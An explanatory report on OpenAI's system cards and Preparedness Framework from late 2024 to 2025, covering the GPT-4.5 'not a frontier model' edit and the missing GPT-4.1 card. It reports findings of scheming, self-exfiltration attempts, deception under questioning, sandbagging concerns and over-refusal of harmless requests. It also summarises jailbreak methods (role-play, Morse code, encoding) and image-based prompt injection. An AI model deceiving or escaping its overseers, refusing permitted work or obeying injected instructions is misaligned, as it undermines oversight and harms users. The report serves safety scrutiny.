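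So the criticism was right about the Preparedness results, but thezvi went too far in assuming that the refusal and jailbreak scores also came from an older version. He also missed the original card's disclosure that the Preparedness tests used a "near-final" model. He guessed that METR had tested the final o1, but according to the card, METR had an earlier version.

OpenAI had attributed o1's weak hacking scores largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, and it then improved o1's instruction-following before release. The released o1 would therefore probably have scored higher on those tasks, as Roon's comments also suggest. The published scores may understate its ability, though higher scores would not necessarily have meant medium risk.

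OpenAI again did not mention pro mode in the added passage, so the question about it remained open. In a footnote, OpenAI limited the card to the two versions it had named, and excluded an improved o1 that it launched on December 17 and any later update. The o1-pro version that developers could use from March 2025 was dated March 19. OpenAI's developer page does not state which version of o1 it was built on, so it is unclear whether even the tests of ordinary o1 were done on the same network as o1-pro.

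## GPT-4.5 and the words "not a frontier model", February 2025

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, the day it launched the model. The dispute over the card was about the opening sentence of the section on Preparedness results, where OpenAI first wrote that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". It removed those words the same day. They mattered because OpenAI had said that month that it published cards for "new frontier AI systems", so whether a model got a card at all could depend on whether OpenAI called it a frontier model.

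GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, was OpenAI's largest model. The company built it mainly by scaling up unsupervised learning, in which a network learns patterns from a huge amount of text. Unlike o1, GPT-4.5 does not reason at length before answering.

### How the sentence appeared and disappeared

The public saw the system card before OpenAI announced the model. Nathan Lambert recalled in *GPT-4.5*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that the card was the first material to appear, before the livestream and the launch post. The Verge's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, warns it’s not a frontier AI model* and VentureBeat both described the card as a leak.

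OpenAI then held its livestream, published the launch post and opened the model to ChatGPT Pro subscribers and paying developers. Reporters quoted the sentence in their first stories. At 2:40 p.m. Pacific time, TechCrunch updated *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet* to report that OpenAI had removed the sentence in a new version of the card hours after the release. That evening, Kahn (2025) wrote in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had deleted the sentence "for reasons unclear".

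These accounts differ on whether OpenAI formally published the sentence. VentureBeat treated the first version as a leaked document and the second as the official card. Kahn and TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI released the first version with the model and changed it afterwards. OpenAI hosted the first version on its own file server, so somebody at the company had uploaded it. Staff may have put the file online early, ready for the launch, and replaced it after outsiders found it, in which case OpenAI corrected something close to a draft. If Kahn and TechCrunch are right, OpenAI edited a safety document it had already released.

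### The original passage and the revision

The passage in the first version of the card, OpenAI (2025), was two sentences long. In the first, OpenAI wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model ..." (large language model), and that it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold. In the second, OpenAI said the model had wider knowledge, better writing and a more refined personality, but no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with earlier reasoning models, and that it performed below o1, o3-mini and deep research, a reasoning model for long research tasks, on most Preparedness evaluations.

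| Claim in the original passage | Press accounts of the revised card |
|---|---|
| Not a frontier model | Removed, according to every account |
| OpenAI's largest language model | Part of the line that VentureBeat quoted as removed |
| More than ten times GPT-4's computational efficiency | Part of the line that VentureBeat quoted as removed |
| No "net-new frontier capabilities" | Ambiguous: The Verge quoted the claim, then reported that OpenAI had removed "this mention" |
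| Below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most Preparedness evaluations | Ambiguous, for the same reason |

OpenAI still describes GPT-4.5 as its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet" in the introduction on its web page for the *GPT-4.5 system card*. The four risk ratings on that page match those in the first version. VentureBeat wrote of "notable differences" between the two versions but described only the removed line.

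OpenAI's only known explanation is in the same article, where a spokesperson said the line had turned out to be inaccurate. The line included both the claim that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model and an efficiency figure, so the spokesperson could have meant that either one was wrong.

The efficiency figure was open to misreading. "Computational efficiency" may have meant that OpenAI got more out of each unit of training computation, but it could equally be read to mean that GPT-4.5 was cheap to run. That reading is hard to reconcile with the price. According to Interconnects, developers paid 2.5 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for the 8,000-token version of GPT-4. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said it was unsure whether it would keep offering it to developers. OpenAI may therefore have cut the sentence to withdraw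 the efficiency claim, and removed the frontier label only as a side effect. OpenAI's web page for the card has no note about the revision, so readers who missed the press reports would not know that the sentence had existed.

### What the card reported

The first version of the card was 31 pages long and gave detailed results. Critics had complained in December that OpenAI ran o1's Preparedness tests on an earlier version of the model. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI tested versions throughout training and finished with automated tests on the model it launched. The Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 medium risk overall, with medium ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low ratings for cybersecurity and model autonomy.

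OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium risk on biology because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The company considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. One test had long questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. Before OpenAI applied its safeguards, the model scored from 0% on formulation to 59% on magnification, the stage of producing a larger quantity. With safeguards, it scored 0% on all five because it refused to answer. GPT-4.5 also scored 56% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with a human average of 40%. It scored 29% on BioLP-Bench, the test of laboratory protocols on which o1 had come close to the experts.

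The persuasion tests were games between two models. In one, GPT-4.5 played a con artist and tried to get GPT-4o to give up some of an imaginary $100. It succeeded in 57% of conversations, more often than any other model OpenAI tested, partly by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research succeeded less often but took more money in total. In the other game, the model had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without arousing suspicion. GPT-4.5 won 72% of the time and deep research 24%. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models persuade people, since the victim was always GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that real influence operations often rely on repeated exposure, and that it was reconsidering how to test for them.

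In hacking competitions, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school tasks, 16% of the college tasks and 2% of the professional ones, with twelve attempts at each. It did slightly better than o1 on the two easier levels and much worse on the hardest, where o1 had solved 13%.

METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training ended. It ran quick experiments with software it had tuned for o1, and placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1. It estimated that the model could complete tasks that take about 30 minutes with 50% reliability. OpenAI also showed METR some of its internal results, which helped METR check its own. But METR cautioned that testing a model only after training gives outsiders a limited basis for judging safety. It suggested testing models during development and checking for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly.

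Apollo Research ran six tests of scheming, in which it told the model to pursue a goal at all costs. GPT-4.5 schemed in three of them, whereas o1 had schemed in all six. In the test of self-exfiltration, where a model tries to copy itself out of its developer's control, GPT-4.5 tried this in 2% of cases. It also kept deceiving Apollo when questioned afterwards. Apollo had encouraged this behavior by giving the model a hidden scratchpad and telling it to be creative. Apollo concluded that GPT-4.5 posed less risk of scheming than o1.

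OpenAI did not recruit people to attack GPT-4.5 directly, a common part of a system card that it had included for GPT-4o. Instead, it reused prompts from the red teaming of o3-mini and deep research, reasoning that current models still failed many of them. Reused prompts make scores easy to compare between models, but they cannot reveal a weakness that only GPT-4.5 has.

### Lower capability and weaker resistance to jailbreaks

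OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o1 on several tests of resistance to misuse. In the table, a score of 1 is the safest possible result.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that human red teamers wrote | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Red-teaming prompts from o3-mini | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Red-teaming prompts from deep research | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
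| Tutor under orders to withhold answers | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

StrongReject is an academic collection of known jailbreak techniques. For each harmful request, OpenAI counted only the 10% of techniques that worked best, so the score approximates how well a model resists a well-informed attacker. Higher scores are safer. GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 and o1 scored 0.87. The prompts from deep research cover risky advice, such as how to plan an attack. GPT-4.5 answered 54% of them unsafely, and o1 answered 32% unsafely.

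o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on most of OpenAI's tests of dangerous capability. It was also much harder to jailbreak, probably because it can consider its safety rules while it reasons. On the deep research prompts, all three reasoning models scored between 0.61 and 0.68, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 scored 0.40 and 0.46. o3-mini scored only 0.26 on the o3-mini prompts, but OpenAI had collected those by attacking o3-mini alone, which put that model at a disadvantage.

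Skilled attackers could still get past GPT-4.5's safeguards, but the model also refused many harmless requests. On a test that combined text with images, it complied with only 31% of harmless requests, compared with 96% for o1.

Weak jailbreak resistance also makes the biology results less reassuring. GPT-4.5 scored 0% on the weapons questions with safeguards because it refused to answer, but a jailbreak can get around refusals. The 59% score on one stage shows that the model had some of the knowledge. OpenAI did not report results for the biology test with jailbreaks added. It did list other protections that might stop an attacker who got past the refusals, including removing some weapons-related material from the training data and monitoring for misuse.

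The comparison with o1 is a reason not to base the decision to publish a system card on capability alone. If OpenAI had published cards only for models that outperformed its previous best, nobody outside the company would have seen the score of 0.34.

### Applying "frontier model" to GPT-4.5

If "frontier" means the most training computation, GPT-4.5 qualified. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI used more computing power and data than for any earlier release, and Lambert called it the biggest model the general public had been able to test. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for the computation. Lambert estimated about ten times GPT-4's, based on five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and twice as much data, but warned that such guesses have wide margins of error. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also suggested "possibly 10x more", though compared with GPT-4o.

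The 2023 Preparedness Framework required new evaluations whenever computation doubled, so a tenfold increase meant OpenAI had to test GPT-4.5 whatever it called the model. Disclosure laws have since begun using computation as a threshold, and OpenAI adopted California's definition of frontier models in its later governance framework.

Kahn defined frontier models by capability, as systems "at the leading edge". By this definition, whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model depends on the test. The table gives percentages from OpenAI's launch post, with o3-mini on its high reasoning setting. SWE-Bench Verified tests models on repairing real software faults, and SWE-Lancer tests them on freelance programming jobs.

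| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA, science | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| General knowledge in many languages | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed but was 51 points behind o3-mini in mathematics. It led on knowledge, answering 62.5% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 47% for o1 and 15% for o3-mini. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week, scored higher on SWE-Bench Verified.

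GPT-4.5 led in factual knowledge but fell well short in mathematics, which makes it hard to classify under the voluntary commitments. The White House text applied only to models more powerful overall than existing ones, and it is hard to argue that GPT-4.5 surpassed the best reasoning models overall. The Seoul definition does not clearly include or exclude a model with such uneven abilities.

A model can also count as frontier because it brings new risks. GPT-4.5 mostly didn't, according to OpenAI's results. OpenAI rated its overall risk medium, the same as o1's, and wrote that it had found no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. Persuasion was at least a partial exception, since OpenAI described the model's performance on its persuasion games as state of the art, but the rating stayed at medium, as it had been for earlier models.

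### The argument over the label

Lambert concluded that GPT-4.5 "is a frontier model", mainly because of its size, although he found the release unexciting. He accepted that the extra scale had produced no clear jump on the usual benchmarks, but he expected such a model to matter more once OpenAI combined it with reasoning. OpenAI made a similar prediction in its launch post, calling models like GPT-4.5 a stronger foundation for reasoning.

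The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that it was odd for OpenAI to say that the largest model it had trained was not a frontier model. Zvi Mowshowitz took up Ord's point in *On GPT-4.5* (2025), writing that the label matters in practice because some of OpenAI's safety commitments apply only to frontier models. A company that can decide which models are frontier can also decide which models those commitments cover. Mowshowitz accepted the safety findings, and wrote "I buy it" about the conclusion that GPT-4.5 brought no new risks.

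OpenAI added to the confusion in its launch post by describing GPT-4.5 as "at the frontier of what is possible in unsupervised learning". This doesn't strictly contradict the card, because a model can lead in one training method and trail in overall ability. But OpenAI used "frontier" to refer to scale in the post and capability in the card on the same day, without defining the term in either document.

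There is still a good case for the original wording. OpenAI acknowledged the model's size in the same sentence and explained in the next that it meant capabilities. Readers learned that the company's biggest and most expensive model was weaker than o1 on most of the dangerous-capability tests, which a launch post would be unlikely to emphasize. Sam Altman gave customers a similar warning, writing that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI also didn't gain an exemption through the label in this instance, since it ran the tests and published the results anyway.

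That defense works for GPT-4.5 because OpenAI published a system card. "Not a frontier model" would be harder to justify as a reason for publishing no card, since readers would have no results to check the claim against.

Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to confirm officially that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to automatically classify as frontier any future model that used more computation than its predecessors. His rule would remove most of the company's discretion, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was following it, because the company did not disclose how much computation it used. The rule would also miss a product such as o1-pro if "computation" meant training computation.

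### The argument over the edit

If the sentence was inaccurate, correcting it within hours was better than leaving it in place. If the first file was a leaked draft, OpenAI had little obligation to document every change. Other passages suggest that OpenAI finished that version in a hurry, so the sentence about the frontier may have been careless too. OpenAI wrote early on that it would detail the results of an "external red teaming campaign", then said a few pages later that it had used existing prompts in place of direct human red teaming. It reported no significant increase in safety risk in the introduction, but wrote in the conclusion that GPT-4.5 "increases certain risks".

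A short note explaining the deletion would still have taken OpenAI very little effort. The deleted line was the first sentence of the section on catastrophic risk, and journalists had already reported it as the company's position. Without a note, a reader who compared the versions could not tell whether OpenAI had changed its mind about the model, corrected a number or objected to the press coverage. The spokesperson's remark to VentureBeat did little to clarify this, and few later readers of the card would have known to look for it.

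The edit left the risk ratings unchanged, and no report describes a changed test result, but it made the label's meaning less clear. By calling the line inaccurate, OpenAI seemed to imply that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, but it did not explain what made it one. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reports that in April a spokesperson applied the deleted words to GPT-4.1, this time as the reason for not publishing a card.

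## GPT-4.1 and the decision not to publish a card, April 2025

On April 14, 2025, 46 days after launching GPT-4.5, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for developers. It published no system card for any of them.

### The API launch

In its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, OpenAI said the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board", with the largest gains in programming and following instructions. The main evidence was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software faults. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems and GPT-4o 33.2%, a gain of 21.4 points. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because their solutions would not run on its computers. If those count as failures, GPT-4.1's score falls to 52.1%. OpenAI also claimed a lead of 26.6 points over GPT-4.5, but the table at the end of the post lists GPT-4.5 at 38.0%, which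 makes the lead 16.6 points.

GPT-4.1's context window held a million tokens, up from GPT-4o's 128,000. That is enough for more than eight copies of the code of React, a widely used programming library. It was also 125 times the size of GPT-4's 8,000-token window, which OpenAI had said limited that model's use in cyberattacks. GPT-4.1 was less reliable with longer inputs. In a test where it had to pick out one of two nearly identical passages, it was right 57.2% of the time at 128,000 tokens and 46.3% at a million.

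GPT-4.1 cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, and OpenAI calculated that a typical query cost 26% less than with GPT-4o. OpenAI recommended the models for building agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. It also announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on July 14, because GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many key capabilities and was much cheaper and faster. This gave developers three months to replace GPT-4.5, which had a 31-page system card, with GPT-4.1, which had no system card.

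The launch post doesn't discuss safety or report any safety scores. Even GPT-4o mini had received four paragraphs on safety. OpenAI did include test results from customers, such as Thomson Reuters, which found that GPT-4.1 made its legal assistant 17% more accurate at reviewing several documents together.

### The reason OpenAI gave

The day after the launch, OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model," so "there won't be a ..." Amdo did not define "frontier model." If it meant the most capable models, the results in OpenAI's launch post support Amdo's statement fairly well. The table shows percentages, with o1 and o3-mini on their high reasoning settings.

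| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, rewriting whole code files | 51.6 | 30.7 | not given | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Telling apart two similar passages in a long text | 57.2 | 31.9 | 38.5 | 22.1 | 18.7 |

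GPT-4.1 was well behind the reasoning models in mathematics and science, and its programming results were mixed. ITPro's *OpenAI wants developers using its new GPT-4.1 models* pointed out that o3-mini led it by 15 points on Aider polyglot. GPT-4.1's lead over o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified depends on the setup. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, it reported a score of 61.0% for o3-mini on that test, which would have put o3-mini ahead of GPT-4.1. OpenAI warned in its GPT-4.1 post that scores vary greatly with the prompts and tools used. According to heise online's *GPT-4.1 is here*, Google's and Anthropic's models did better than GPT-4.1 on programming tests.

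OpenAI's use of "frontier" a day later, on April 15, is harder to reconcile with this. It promised to continue publishing its Preparedness findings with each frontier model release, "just as we've done for" GPT-4o, o1, Operator (an agent that uses a web browser), o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Including GPT-4o is easy to defend, because it was among the best models when it came out in 2024. But GPT-4.5 was less than seven weeks old, and OpenAI was withdrawing it in favor of GPT-4.1. If OpenAI counted GPT-4.5 as a frontier release because of its size, it was judging GPT-4.5 by size and GPT-4.1 by capability.

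### The critics' case

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told TechCrunch that system cards are "the AI industry's main tool for transparency" and for describing the testing a company did. He noted that no law required a card, so each company could decide whether and when to publish one. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required many developers to audit their public models and publish safety evaluations.

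TechCrunch compared the missing card with what OpenAI had told governments. It cited the October 2023 statement for the UK summit and a statement made before the February 2025 Paris AI summit that cards give valuable insight into a model's risks. The 2023 statement supports the critics better because it covered any new AI system that OpenAI deployed, which plainly included GPT-4.1. By February 2025 OpenAI had narrowed the wording to frontier systems, so it could say that it was following its latest description of its practice, though it had written that description only two months earlier.

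Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, because more sophisticated models can pose higher risks. His argument is strongest for programming, since the skills for repairing software overlap with those for attacking it. It is weaker for dangerous knowledge in biology or chemistry, because someone looking for the most capable model in those fields could already pay for o1, which had a card and scored higher on science questions.

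But o1 was also much harder to jailbreak than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which, like GPT-4.1, don't reason at length before answering. An attacker might get more help from a slightly weaker model that seldom refuses than from a stronger one that usually does. OpenAI's comparison of capabilities can't show whether this applies to GPT-4.1, but the refusal and jailbreak scores that a card would normally include could.

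TechCrunch also described a wider decline in safety reporting. Google had been slow to publish safety reports for its models, and critics had complained in December about the difference between the o1 that OpenAI tested and the one it released. Twelve former OpenAI employees, including Adler, had just asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving its safety testers less time and fewer resources. These events gave outsiders reason to want more than an assurance about GPT-4.1, though they are not evidence about the model itself.

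### The late card for deep research

TechCrunch's list also included deep research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. OpenAI released it weeks before publishing the system card. TechCrunch placed the launch in March, but OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) is dated February 2. The agent used an early version of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had not yet released. At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use deep research, and they were limited to 100 queries a month.

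The original post said little about safety testing. The next day, OpenAI added a note that it had run Preparedness evaluations on an early version of o3 and rated it medium risk. It promised to publish a system card when it opened the product to Plus subscribers, and did so. Willison (2025) recorded in *Deep research System Card* that Plus users were getting access on February 25, the date on the card.

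Pro subscribers had been using deep research for 23 days when OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025). The card disclosed two facts that the February note had left out. The Safety Advisory Group had rated the model medium in all four risk categories, and it was the first OpenAI model to reach medium in cybersecurity. Outside testers had got past some refusals with role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. One tester had used the agent to find the communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence.

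OpenAI had also tested prompt injection, a serious risk for a product that reads untrusted web pages. The most successful attack used images as well as text. Its hidden instructions made a version without the new protections insert a random location into its answer in 18.5% of 27 trials, compared with 2.6% of 38 trials for the protected version. The samples were small, but the results would have been useful to the first subscribers.

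According to the deep research card, OpenAI did its main safety testing before the Pro launch, then ran further human and automated tests over the following weeks while limiting the number of users. That makes the delay less serious than TechCrunch's summary might suggest. It also makes deep research an imperfect precedent for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released to all developers at once, without a rating or a later card.

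### OpenAI's reply in May

OpenAI said in April that GPT-4.1 would be available only through the API, but on May 14 it added the model to ChatGPT for Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. Free users also got GPT-4.1 mini, which replaced GPT-4o mini. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* quoted chief product officer Kevin Weil recommending GPT-4.1 for programming because "we built it for developers".

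Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, answered the critics on X the same day, saying that OpenAI had run evaluations before the API launch. In the part of his reply quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025), he wrote that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities or ways of using it and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", so the safety considerations were "substantial" but different from those for frontier models. OpenAI also opened its Safety Evaluations Hub that day.

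Heidecke's explanation was much better than Amdo's because it gave criteria. New kinds of input or output can bring new risks, which is why OpenAI had written cards about image input and speech. A model that handles the same kinds of input and output as an older model, and is no more capable than a stronger existing one, should pose fewer unexpected risks.

OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a full card even though it fit both of Heidecke's criteria poorly, since it introduced no new modality and was weaker than o1 on most of OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. The criteria also don't cover GPT-4.1's million-token context window, which changed what users could ask the model to do but was neither a new modality nor a matter of general intelligence.

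The comparison with o3 also has a timing problem, because o3 was still unreleased when GPT-4.1 came out on April 14. ITPro reported that Sam Altman expected it within a couple of weeks. OpenAI's staff knew how good o3 was, but developers deciding that day whether to trust GPT-4.1 could try only deep research, which used an early version of o3.

### Which models OpenAI had to test

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework on April 15, the day after the API launch. The 2023 version therefore applied when GPT-4.1 came out, and the new one when the model reached ChatGPT.

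The 2023 framework required OpenAI to run tests often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change", and whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.1's compute, so outsiders cannot apply the doubling rule. The broader rule almost certainly covered the model, because a rise from 33.2% to 54.6% on software repairs is not trivial and the framework used programming ability to define its risk levels for model autonomy. A model would rate medium if it could complete well-specified coding tasks on a simple codebase, and high if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a real one.

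The rule in the 2023 framework depends on changes in capability and has no exception for models below the frontier. A summary of the framework that thezvi reproduced leaves some room for a narrower reading, because in it OpenAI promised to evaluate "all our frontier models". If OpenAI did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model, it might argue that the promise did not cover the model.

Section 3.2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this with a test based on danger. The test covers any new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability ..." and whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed in a Safeguards Report, an internal document on protections. The framework sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole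 attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the rule covers:

- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, even if only staff use it
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, if earlier reports no longer apply
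- an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

GPT-4.1 doesn't clearly match any of the examples. OpenAI denied that it was a frontier model, and although developers could build agents with it, it was not an agent that advanced the frontier. The last example comes closest because the gain in programming was large, but OpenAI had trained the model for that, so the gain was hardly unexpected.

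Under the new framework's general rule, too, OpenAI could reasonably have decided that GPT-4.1 did not require Preparedness tests. OpenAI wrote in the framework that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. If deep research had only reached Medium in cybersecurity, GPT-4.1 had little chance of reaching High. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce the decision.

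That conclusion depends on knowing roughly how capable the model is, which is what the tests measure. Running them would not have been a great burden, because the new framework introduced "scalable evaluations", automated tests that OpenAI designed to keep up with frequent releases. The framework requires these tests for every covered model before deployment, and staff then compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group.

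The treatment of GPT-4.1 mini and nano depends on the same decision. A footnote exempts models distilled or fine-tuned from one that OpenAI has already found to be below High, unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain. OpenAI has not explained how it made the two models. If it distilled them from GPT-4.1, the exemption would apply only if it had first assessed GPT-4.1. Mini scored 49.6% on AIME, slightly higher than GPT-4.1.

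### What OpenAI had to publish

The 2023 framework did not require publication, so OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 without a card and still comply. OpenAI promised in section 5.2 of the new framework to release information about Preparedness results "for major deployments". This must include the scope of testing, the evaluations in each tracked category, the reasons for the decision to deploy, and any other decisive factors. For a model beyond High, OpenAI must also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarize any of this information to protect safety or intellectual property.

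OpenAI does not define "major deployments". In ordinary English, a deployment is major if many people use or depend on it. GPT-4.1's arrival in ChatGPT was major in that sense, since every free user got the mini version. But the same sentence gives the purpose as public awareness of "frontier AI capabilities", and the accompanying announcement promised findings only for frontier releases. OpenAI can therefore interpret "major" to mean "frontier", and it decides which meaning applies.

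The disclosure rule also applies only if there are results to disclose, and OpenAI may have had no Preparedness results for GPT-4.1 if section 3.2 did not cover it. Even a model that both sections cover would not need a complete system card, because section 5.2 does not mention refusal rates, jailbreak scores or tests for bias.

| Question | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI have to run Preparedness tests on GPT-4.1? | Almost certainly | Probably not, unless it had a plausible chance of reaching High |
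| Did OpenAI have to publish the results? | No | Unclear, because "major deployments" has no definition |

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who had also commented on the GPT-4o card, welcomed the testing rule, which he considered broad. He was less impressed by the disclosure rule. He expected OpenAI to keep sharing what it already shared, which he thought was too little. The 2023 framework had promised independent audits of the risk scorecard, while the new one provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI decides a deployment warrants it. He called this "weaker but more honest" because he believed OpenAI had ignored its promise of audits.

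Two other changes reduced what future readers could learn. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It also dropped the low and medium ratings, which it said had played no practical part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on LessWrong, gives two reasons for dropping them: OpenAI had always been willing to release medium-risk models, and every decent model would now rate at least medium. But the old ratings had let readers see that deep research was the first OpenAI model to rate above low in cybersecurity, which the new scale would not show because low and medium would both count as below High.

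### Untested or unpublished

Amdo spoke about the card but not about testing, so a reader could have concluded either that OpenAI had skipped the tests or that it had run them and withheld the results. Releasing GPT-4.1 without Preparedness tests would probably have broken the 2023 framework. Running the tests and publishing nothing would have complied with it, but left customers unable to check the company's judgment. Adler complained about disclosure and did not allege that OpenAI had skipped the tests.

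Heidecke said that OpenAI ran evaluations before the API launch. These could have been routine checks for refusals and jailbreaks, Preparedness tests for biology and cybersecurity, or both. The distinction matters because GPT-4.1 improved most in programming, and refusal tests don't measure how much a model could help an attacker who gets past the refusals.

OpenAI's own staff could more easily find out whether the company had run Preparedness tests on GPT-4.1 and what rating the model received. The 2023 framework made Preparedness reports and decisions visible to the board and, with some redactions, within the company. Under the 2025 version, employees can request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Outsiders had no such right. For deep research, a short note added the day after launch was enough to tell them that OpenAI had run the tests and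 how it had rated the model. The GPT-4.1 launch post doesn't include one.

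## What tests published after launch showed about GPT-4.1

SplxAI, a security firm, published a test of GPT-4.1 eight days after the launch, and academic researchers presented early findings the next day. OpenAI published some of its own safety scores online in May 2025, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on GPT-4.1 in August. Readers can use these results to judge what a system card might have included in April.

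### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) opened on May 14, 30 days after developers got access to GPT-4.1. It is a web page of scores from four families of tests that OpenAI also uses in its system cards:

- Harmful content: the model should refuse requests that break OpenAI's policies but answer harmless ones. An automated grader checks both.
- Jailbreaks: the model faces prompts that human red teamers wrote, and also the academic test StrongReject.
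- Hallucinations: the model answers about 4,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA, and questions about people from PersonQA, without being able to search the web.
- Instruction hierarchy: when instructions conflict, the model should put system messages first, then the developer's, then the user's.

eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025) summarized the first scores as ranges across OpenAI's models. Most models scored about 0.99 out of 1 for refusing harmful requests. The exceptions, which did slightly worse, were two versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, a model that had by then been on sale for 18 months without a card. GPT-4.1 was not one of the exceptions, so it presumably scored about 0.99 too.

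The models' scores differed much more on the other tests. Scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 on the human-written jailbreaks but from 0.23 to 0.85 on StrongReject. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, the worst model followed the developer's instructions 15% of the time and the best 77%.

In August, in its half of an exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) described how GPT-4.1 did on similar tests. It wrote that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more susceptible to jailbreaks than its reasoning models, and that the hub had already shown this, so GPT-4.1's StrongReject score was probably toward the lower end of the range. The table compares GPT-4.1 with the other two models on the August tests.

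| Test | Compared with GPT-4o | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject jailbreaks | Similar weaknesses | Much less resistant |
| Tutor under orders to withhold answers, with a developer message | Not given | Above 0.75, against above 0.98 for o3 |
| Conflicts between system and user messages | Not given | Worse |
| False statements about real people | Worse | Better |

The StrongReject test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised forms. A simple rewording that usually failed on o3 often got GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to answer, and lightly encoding the request also worked on them. OpenAI's automated grader made many mistakes, but staff who read a large sample of the answers found the weakness of these two models "extremely clear".

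The result on false statements shows that o3 was not safer in every respect. It tended to answer questions about people when it did not know the facts. The test is strict, since one wrong detail fails a whole biography, and OpenAI notes that models do very well on such questions when they can search the web. This result concerns ordinary reliability, while the jailbreak scores are relevant to both petty and catastrophic misuse.

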